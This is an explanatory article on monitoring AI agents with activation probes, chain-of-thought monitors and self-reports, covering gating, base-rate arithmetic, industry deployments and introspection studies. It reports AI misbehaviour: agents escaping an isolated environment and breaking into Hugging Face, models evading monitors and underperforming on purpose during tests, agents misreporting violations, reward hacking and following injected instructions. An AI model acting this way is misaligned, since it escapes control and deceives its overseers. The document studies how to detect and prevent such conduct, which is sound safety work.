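The probe gave little early warning. Its score of 0.58 was statistically better than the text monitors' scores, but close to chance. The 0.94 was measured after the agent had written its reasoning and before it wrote the tool call. By then the written reasoning contained the plan, and the text monitors matched the probe or slightly beat it. The chain-of-thought monitor produced scores for only about a third of the cases, and on those it beat the probe by 0.022.

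The last two rows explain part of the 0.94. A probe can separate stopping a cluster from looking up its cost without using any information about permission. Telling a forbidden stop from a permitted one is harder, and both text monitors did better than the probe on that task, probably because the permission was written in the text they read.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would later misreport a violation. This was even harder, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in the main pre-registered test. The probe performed better relative to text monitors when the agent was less candid in its reasoning text.

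### What the probe has learned to detect

A high score on a test doesn't establish what a probe is measuring. The paired tasks allow one check, because the two versions are the same until the agent reads the decisive fact, so monitors should score at about chance before then. All of them scored between 0.48 and 0.51 at that point. The check matters because the researchers had found that they could read a run's random seed, the number that sets its random choices, from the model's activations. If the two versions had used recognizably different seeds, a probe could have scored well by detecting the seed. To prevent this, the researchers scrambled the seeds and balanced them across the versions.

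Fayyazi and colleagues also tested the probe on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and signs them in the user's name. The agents mistook the instructions for the user's and carried them out, and the probe did not flag their actions. The researchers conclude that the probe detects whether an agent believes an action is unauthorized. After they refitted it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated agents following injected instructions from those doing legitimate work, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98.

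A measure of what an agent believes may be just what an incident investigator needs, since it bears on whether the agent knew, but a payment system guarded by that measure is unprotected whenever the agent is sincerely wrong.

Early results with probes looked better. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models they had trained to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. They built one probe from just two examples, an AI answering "yes" and an AI answering "no" when asked whether it is helpful. This probe picked out the prompts that triggered misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. But deliberate training may leave an unusually clear trace, so misbehaviour that arises by itself may be harder to find.

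### Calibration and retraining

AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks cases. Adding the same amount to every score would leave AUROC unchanged, but the probe would flag more cases at the old threshold. A developer therefore has to check the threshold separately. Fayyazi and colleagues set theirs to flag 10% of authorized critical actions in the development scenarios. In new scenarios, the probe flagged between 7% and 14% of such actions, depending on the model, and caught between 84% and 98% of violations.

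Retraining the model can cause a larger shift. A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model, and more training can change what those activations represent. The old probe would still produce scores, and nothing in them would reveal the problem. Similarly, the level transmitter at Texas City kept producing readings with settings meant for a different liquid.

To recalibrate the probe, a developer can run the labelled examples through the new model and measure again how many violations the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises. This is in effect a proof test. If the results are poor, the developer can refit the probe's weights, which takes minutes. Collecting new examples takes longer, especially for a probe that reads an agent's own work. The retrained agent may break rules in new ways, so records of its predecessor's violations may no longer be representative.

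Developers could also destroy the signal by accident if they use a probe's alarms as a penalty in training. The model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to misbehave without triggering the probe. A second probe that isn't used in training could help distinguish these outcomes, though the two probes may share weaknesses. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to evade their probe, but they cite other research in which models learned to evade similar monitors.

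### Using a probe to stop actions

Fayyazi and colleagues also connected the probe to a *gate*, which checks each tool call before it runs. When the probe raised a flag, the software made the agent redo the turn with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the agent's activations to push it towards permitted behaviour.

Steering a single turn cut Gemma-4's violations on that turn from 41% to 5.5%. But when the researchers let the episodes run for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all. The agent still had the same goal and unfinished task. The researchers therefore checked every action, and in a further version they steered at the first flag and sent any later flagged action to an approver.

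| Model | Violations when steering at every flag | Violations when steering once, then asking | Authorized tasks completed when steering once, then asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers began each run just before a point where the agent had previously committed a violation. Three of the models improved greatly, but gpt-oss still committed the violation in most runs.

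The approver in these tests applied the simulation's own permission rule, so it was always right, whereas a real approver would sometimes be wrong. The researchers also tried a language model as approver and let it refer unclear cases to a person. It referred about a quarter of them and kept the safety gain, but it was tested on recorded requests rather than in live episodes.

At the decision itself, a gate that used the chain-of-thought monitor prevented about as many violations as one that used the probe. But the probe used only about a hundred-millionth of the computation of the agent's own turn, while the monitor used 4 to 64 times as much as the turn and took 33 seconds per call.

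### Why most flags can be false

Suppose agents take 10,000 critical actions, of which 1% are unauthorized, and a probe catches 90% of the unauthorized actions but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 90 unauthorized actions and 990 authorized ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized | 90 | 10 | 100 |
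| Authorized | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, about 8%, are correct. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. A flag is nine times as likely for an unauthorized action as for an authorized one (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so it raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 1:11, or one violation for every 11 false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. If 10% of critical actions were unauthorized, half the flags would be correct. If only 0.1% were, fewer than one in 100 would be. In the data that Fayyazi and colleagues used to compare forbidden actions with permitted ones, about 15% were violations, and with the same error rates about 61% of flags would be correct. The same probe therefore looks worse when it monitors agents that rarely commit violations.

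Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the probe then misses more violations. If 1% of actions are unauthorized, the probe would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%, while still catching 90% of violations, for half its flags to be right.

Another option is to have a second monitor check the flagged actions. If it has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real violations and 99 of the 990 false alarms, so 45% of the confirmed flags will be correct. The two monitors together will miss 19 violations, compared with 10 for the first alone. If the second monitor tends to misclassify the same harmless actions as the first, it will confirm more of the false alarms.

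In this example, the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged actions, about 0.1%, are unauthorized, so the probe cuts the number of actions that need a close look by almost nine-tenths but misses a tenth of the violations. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed violation could do and on what happens after a flag. Having an agent redo a turn takes seconds, while holding up a hospital's payments could itself cause harm.

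### Which developers use probes

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes on working models. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes that now check for cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had begun using probes to flag potential misuse of Claude as it generates a response. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a related system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody hired to attack that system found a single method that reliably extracted detailed answers to all the target questions.

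Those probes are mainly for detecting people's misuse of a model. OpenAI also uses probes to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face break-in, probes run on every token that a monitored model generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. If its probes use about as little computation as those in the Fayyazi study, the later stages account for nearly all of that.

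OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes four layers, starting with the probes. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, which makes sense when a second layer checks the flags. It also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.

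This sample can be used to estimate how many violations the probes miss, which can't be learned from counting their alarms. In the example above, a 5% sample of the unflagged actions would contain half a violation on average, too few to learn anything from. With a million actions instead of 10,000, it would contain about 50. The estimate would still leave out violations that the next layer can't recognize either.

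OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward, and for internal use of Codex, its programming agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they raise too many alarms in these cases.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the whole system by replaying the records of a past failure, the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is useful, but it is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the system after studying this one.

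In September, the system did catch something new. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured service. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The probes may have played no part in the detection, since the most advanced training runs bypass them.

Companies that don't develop their own models can buy similar tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a model shows a clear internal signal when it earns its reward by cheating, and that probes can detect this signal. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so an independent test of the probes would be stronger evidence than its own.

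### Chain of thought as by-product or self-report

A chain of thought can resemble the working someone writes down while multiplying two long numbers, or the tidier account they might give if asked afterwards how they did it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then partly a by-product of the work. On an easier problem, the model may not need the text, which is then closer to a self-report and could leave out almost anything.

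A monitor that reads the chain of thought benefits from the first case but is vulnerable in the second. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a promising but imperfect opportunity that might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Some omissions in a model's written reasoning are easy to produce. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still be useful. Exame also cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't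 mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

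OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in text that looks unrelated, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the idea of a by-product, since a model still has to write out the steps of a task that is too hard to do without them.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Fewer flags may not mean less misbehaviour when a model has also become harder to monitor. If, hypothetically, monitors had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra less likely to break restrictions, but the flag count can't show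 whether behaviour improved without a separate estimate of how much misbehaviour the monitor misses.

Part of the decline may come from design choices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly so the model can compute more before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

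In November, OpenAI researchers examined the models from GPT-5 to Astra. Inc. Russia reports that they attributed the loss of transparency to greater ability, training methods, architecture and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. The researchers also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors. That control is therefore an indirect sign of risk and doesn't show that a model is deceiving anyone.

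A monitor can also miss more violations when it has more text to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation of the result. A plausible justification in the text may have led the monitor to overlook violations, and two models from the same family may tend to miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, so AISI couldn't compare the result with that of another company's model. In other published tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems that they couldn't detect from the actions alone.

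AISI tests models from several developers before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work, a problem that applies to probes as much as to monitoring a model's text.

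### Reading what a model could have written

As models write down less of their reasoning, measuring the unwritten part becomes more important. An ordinary probe detects only a property that someone chose in advance. Anthropic has published two methods that are less restricted in what they can find.

The first tool, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to write it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described the tool in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers found that a model can report what the lens picks out, hold it in place when asked, and use it for intermediate steps in reasoning that never appears as text.

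Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, which excludes, for example, the activity that adjusts their posture. The comparison has prompted questions about consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, notes that Anthropic's work doesn't settle them either way.

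The finding suggests that an outside instrument can detect some reasoning steps that an agent doesn't write down. If an agent silently considers whether anyone will notice a change, the lens might detect this even when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. But the lens covers only the part of the model that holds what the model could put into words. It would miss anything that influences an action without entering that part, so a clean result would not rule out a problem.

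The second method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Nobody has to label examples, which removes one way for a developer's assumptions to influence the results. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the company found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

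Both translating models start as copies of the model under study, so they may share its blind spots. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can be fluent but partly wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

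## What AI models report about their own internal states

Doctors measure pain mainly by asking the patient to rate it from 0 to 10, and no scan or blood test can replace the answer. Pulse and facial expression help when someone can't speak, but fear also raises the pulse, and people who have been in pain for years may look calm. If a scan finds nothing and the patient still hurts, the doctor will often conclude that the scan missed something. There is less reason to trust most other self-reports over instruments.

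Doctors have reasons to trust patients' pain ratings. They have felt pain themselves, and their patients have similar nervous systems. Volunteers rate their pain higher as a plate pressed against their skin gets hotter, and lower after a local anaesthetic. In trials of an effective painkiller, patients who don't know whether they took the drug or a dummy pill report less pain on average if they took the drug. These tests can't confirm an individual rating, but they show that ratings respond to causes the experimenters control. Doctors also allow for patients who understate their pain or who may exaggerate it to get a prescription.

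Language models learn to write from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could produce a convincing description of an internal state whether or not it had one. Its design is also so unlike a brain that people can't judge the description by comparing the model with themselves. But researchers can control a model's internal state far more precisely than doctors can control a patient's. They can change the model's activations while keeping the input text the same, and see whether the report changes.

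### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a neural network, but only because its training taught it to |
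| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through text the model has already written | A model rereads its own strange replies and infers that someone has tampered with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers internally that it is in the state before describing it | Stimulation pushes the model to write "love", so it ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word |

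By these criteria, the valve light at Three Mile Island was often accurate but never grounded. Internality matters for monitoring because, if a model works out its state from its own transcript, an outside reader could do the same. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to find the pattern for "dust", and did the same for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added a word's pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, identify the concept and stay coherent. Another model graded the answers.

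Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false positives. So did the base models, which had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. No base model identified injections more often than it gave false positives.

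Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, the model was about seven times as likely to correctly report an injection when there was one as to report one when there was none (0.2 ÷ 0.03). A denial was almost no evidence that there had been no injection, because the model failed on about 80% of the trials with one. As a self-test, this has a diagnostic coverage of 20%, and only at settings chosen to give the best result.

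Some failures were visible in the models' output. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, models wrote about the concept as if it were in front of them or produced garbled text.

To test whether the injection simply made a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injection did not increase the number of yes answers. He also changed the prompt so that the model would name a concept whether or not it claimed a detection, in case it was claiming detections only as a way to mention the word. It still detected 18% of injections. The results did depend on the explanation given in the prompt, however. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected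 the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what an incident investigator would want. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the transcript, so anything that corrupts those activations can also produce a false account of what the model intended.

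The experiment can only verify that a model detected an injection and named the concept. The model's claims that a thought felt intense or intrusive may be made up. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.1, so the 20% figure may be out of date.

### A question that changes the answer

The nearest equivalent of the pain scale is to ask a model to rate its own state. Anthropic has used such ratings in assessing its models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings measure in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations with another model that played the user. The researchers built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each reply, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9.

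The models' ratings of their own states depended on their activations. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along a probe's direction, its rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. They also tried 20 random directions of the same size in two small models, where only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than all the random ones.

But the ratings were a poor guide to the model's state before the question. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell, much as sleepiness ratings and reaction times diverged in tired volunteers. In cases with a clear positive link between rating and probe, a probe reading taken before the question explained 2% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for one taken as the model began its answer.

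Asking the model to rate its feelings changed the state being measured. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an ordinary next turn. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so the effect doesn't come from asking about feelings in particular.

Ordinary instruments can disturb what they measure too. Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20°C into 10 grams of water at 80°C, and the thermometer takes as much heat to warm as 2 grams of water. Both settle at

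(10 × 80 + 2 × 20) ÷ 12 = 70°C

A thermometer can cool the water it measures, so it may correctly show 70°C when the water was at 80°C before the measurement. Anyone who knows the thermometer's starting temperature and heat capacity can calculate the original temperature. No one has such a formula for a model's ratings, and too little of the model's earlier state may remain to recover it. Probe readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When the rating question replaced the user's next message, the correlation with the reading from the undisturbed conversation was only 0.12. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the model uses its activations from before the question, though it could in principle.

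The ratings barely distinguished one state from another. A rating was most closely linked to its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A finer statistical test found a slight preference for the right probe. Models' ratings of themselves also tracked their ratings of the user almost as closely as they tracked their ratings of "the assistant". The larger models' ratings were no better at tracking the state before the question or at distinguishing the right state from the others.

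The models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The probes may also detect the mood of the writing rather than a state of the model, because Martorell and Bianchi built them from replies that the models wrote when told to be happy or sad, focused or distracted. Still, a wellbeing rating that hardly matches the mood of the reply just before it would be hard to use as a measurement.

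The researchers worked on a copy, which doctors cannot do. This keeps the question from affecting the rest of the conversation, but the rating still describes the copy after the question has disturbed it. A developer who wants to measure the undisturbed state has to read the activations before asking.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

A self-report is most useful if it contains something an outsider couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this *privileged access*. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for it by having different models predict the same model's behaviour. For example, they predicted the second character of that model's reply to a prompt, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

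AI models were initially poor at predicting their own behaviour. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B, also trained on its own behaviour, had a 17% accuracy advantage in predicting itself over a GPT-4o trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted to match. The method failed on long outputs such as stories.

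Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may silently compute its reply and then read off the second character. This would give the model access to something outsiders lack, but the model would be rehearsing an action, which needn't involve inspecting a state. This ability also has limited value for monitoring, because a developer who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can usually run the prompt.

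Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so GPT-4o might predict Llama badly even if Llama has no access to its own workings. A fairer comparison would be with a nearly identical model, and the 21 open models they studied included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

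Researchers tested whether models have privileged access to their own internal states by choosing questions with a measurable internal answer. For example, a model assigns a probability to "the cats are asleep" and another to "the cats is asleep", and researchers can read both directly. They can also ask the model which sentence is better English. If the model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

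Language models' answers to questions about grammar did not match their own probabilities significantly better than would be expected from how similar the models were to one another. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A test on predicting the next word also gave no evidence of privileged access. The models scored well on grammar whether they were assessed by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences.

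Both findings can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training and asked about something else. Together, the findings suggest that training can produce some self-knowledge, but that a model shouldn't be assumed to have it by default.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a simpler explanation for other positive results. One earlier study showed models a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and used their internal activity to measure how strongly the remembered fact held up against the claim. The models then had to predict which of three strength groups each case fell into. Gemma-3-27B got 48% right. A simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's later processing, got 57%. Facts about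 familiar places probably hold up differently from facts about obscure ones, and a model could learn that pattern without examining its own internal state.

Singh and colleagues also cite a stricter standard from a second paper by Song's group, under which an introspective report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. For a developer with access to the activations, those methods include probes.

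### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

Lindsey's experiment avoids the problem with the place names because the text is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues argue, however, that every injected trial was also unusual, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd without detecting that anyone had altered its activations.

The researchers therefore added trials with an odd prompt and no injection. For example, a prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but both also classified many of the odd prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

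Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Claude because the test requires access to the model's activations. They expect that training could teach a model to make this distinction, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

They also doubt that better scores would settle the matter. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value exceeded a threshold could be very reliable without the model representing its own state. This is a serious objection to claims about self-awareness, but it matters less for safety, since a smoke alarm is useful without representing its own condition. A safety engineer should worry more about the earlier result, because an alarm that responds to anything unusual doesn't identify the fault.

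### Tracing the path from state to report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave models a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The table shows results averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

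| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These scores are for the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and they depend heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA reported an injection in about 87% of the trials that had none.

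Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. In each model, they found a set of 32 "gate" *attention heads* (components that carry information from one place in the text to another) that influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. To test this, they copied activity into the gate heads from a run with an injection at one position, and into the router heads from a run with an injection at another. The model reported the position from the router heads' run about 38% of the time and the position from the gate heads' run only 3% to 5% of the time.

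When researchers reset the gate heads to the activity they had without an injection, models more often answered "none", even though the router heads still held information about the injection's position. A network can thus contain the correct answer but report a wrong one. An instrument attached to the router heads might detect information missing from the report.

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. As they read Lindsey's criteria, it counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and doesn't just translate that change into words. They therefore disagree with Singh and colleagues partly about the definition of introspection. Zou and colleagues didn't include odd prompts like those that had confused Llama and Qwen.

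In an October study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined a state that a model had acquired through training. They trained the model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had preferences about five features, including noise and price, but the researchers showed the model only the choices. They later asked the model how much weight it gave each feature and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its decisions.

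A model can learn a behaviour well before it can describe that behaviour correctly. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report.

Atkinson and colleagues also examined whether accurate reports came from the same source as the decisions they described. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to deciding and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. The groups overlapped too much for the score to classify an individual model reliably. A model can also report accurately and have a low score, perhaps because a separate process produces the right answer.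 Such a report would be accurate but not grounded, and could become inaccurate as soon as the behaviour changed.

### When a report adds to a probe

A model can report a property that nobody had thought to look for, which an ordinary probe cannot do. Opus 4.1 did this when it named the injected concepts without a list to choose from. An investigator could then build a probe for that property or search the action record for signs of it. Such reports need only be right often enough to be worth checking.

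To count as evidence by itself, a model's report about its internal state has to meet a higher standard. The report should change when the state changes but the text doesn't, and it should describe the state as it was before the question was asked. It should also give the investigator information that an outside model couldn't infer from the transcript.

The errors in a model's self-reports should differ from the probe's, to avoid a common-cause failure. For example, if a wellbeing probe and a model's ratings of its own wellbeing both respond to cheerful wording, they will agree even if neither measures wellbeing.

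An agent's own report could add to the evidence from a probe. In the earlier example, a flag from the probe raised the chance of an unauthorized action from 1% to about 8%. Suppose investigators then ask the agent whether it exceeded its authority, and its answers are as informative as Opus 4.1's were about injections, so that it says yes in 20% of cases where it did and 3% of cases where it didn't. If its errors are independent of the probe's, a yes raises the chance to about 38%, but a no lowers it only to about 7%. Nobody has shown that agents report real violations this well, and an agent trying to conceal one would answer no.

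Developers could try to improve models' reports by training them on internal states that software can check. Many models send each token to a few of their many small subnetworks, called *experts*, and ordinary software can record which ones. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a layer with 256 experts, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. The models learned to answer many such questions well above chance, including in kinds of conversation that weren't part of their training. They never learned to report what share of the weight the top expert received. When tiny rounding differences decided between two nearly tied experts, the models could usually name one of the pair but couldn't tell which one the network had used.

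Developers don't need a model to report what software already records. They hope that a model that has reported accurately on states they can check will also report more accurately on states they can't, but this has not been shown.

All these tests checked the model's report against an answer obtained another way. Lindsey knew what he had injected, Song and colleagues read the sentence probabilities, and Atkinson and colleagues worked out the preferences from the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues point out that researchers also can't validate any measure of honest reporting taken from inside the network without some setting where they know the truth.

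Pain researchers know beforehand that a hotter plate should hurt more, but nobody yet knows which change in a model's activations should increase a state such as wellbeing. Geiping notes that a probe is itself an interpretation fitted to data, and that no objective signal exists for calibrating a probe for feelings. Steering a model's activations can therefore show that its rating responds to an internal state, but not that the state is wellbeing.

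## Whether the engineering argument holds for AI agents

High-hazard industries give independent instruments priority over self-reports. Their case for doing so depends on five premises:

1. The fault that causes harm can also corrupt the self-report.
2. Engineers can measure the quantity of interest by another path.
3. Testing can establish how often the instrument fails.
4. The monitored system does not act on the instrument.
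5. There is a known threshold for stepping in and a safe state to move to.

The relief valve at Three Mile Island satisfied all five conditions. The jam that let the coolant escape also left the indicator light wrong. A vibration sensor on the pipe could have detected the steam, engineers could test such a sensor on real valves, and the valve could not influence it. If the sensor had shown flow when the valve should have been shut, the crew could have closed the block valve.

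AI agents vary much more than valves do, so it helps to test the premises on three cases. The first is an agent that proposes actions on an electricity grid, such as opening a switch or letting solar panels export more power. The second is a coding agent that edits a company's software and runs commands on its computers. The third is a claim about a model's intentions, for example that it obeys a rule because it accepts the rule and not because it expects to be watched. The argument is strongest for the grid and weakest for intentions, where only the first premise clearly holds.

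### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Many of the rules on independent instruments come from nuclear power, and some researchers doubt that nuclear technology is a good guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collected the usual objections to the comparison. These are that AI has uses across the economy, it consists of software that is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks.

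Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons. Critics point out that weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) responds by comparing AI with civil nuclear power instead, and considers the objection answered. This is only partly convincing, because a power reactor also has clear physical limits, and its designers know exactly what it is for.

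Hatz makes a better reply, that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The engineering argument also requires only that the five premises be true of a particular system, not that AI resemble reactors in general. Each objection can be matched to the premise it threatens. For example, a measured failure rate may soon be out of date if AI changes quickly, and people who disagree about the risks will also disagree about the threshold for stepping in.

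### Whether the fault corrupts the report

Solar panels raise the voltage on a local grid, so operators cap how much power the panels may export. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated requests to relax these caps. A request was safe if every voltage on the grid stayed between 95% and 105% of its nominal value. Before any change took effect, a *gate* used a computer model of the grid to predict the resulting voltages and rejected the request if any fell outside this range.

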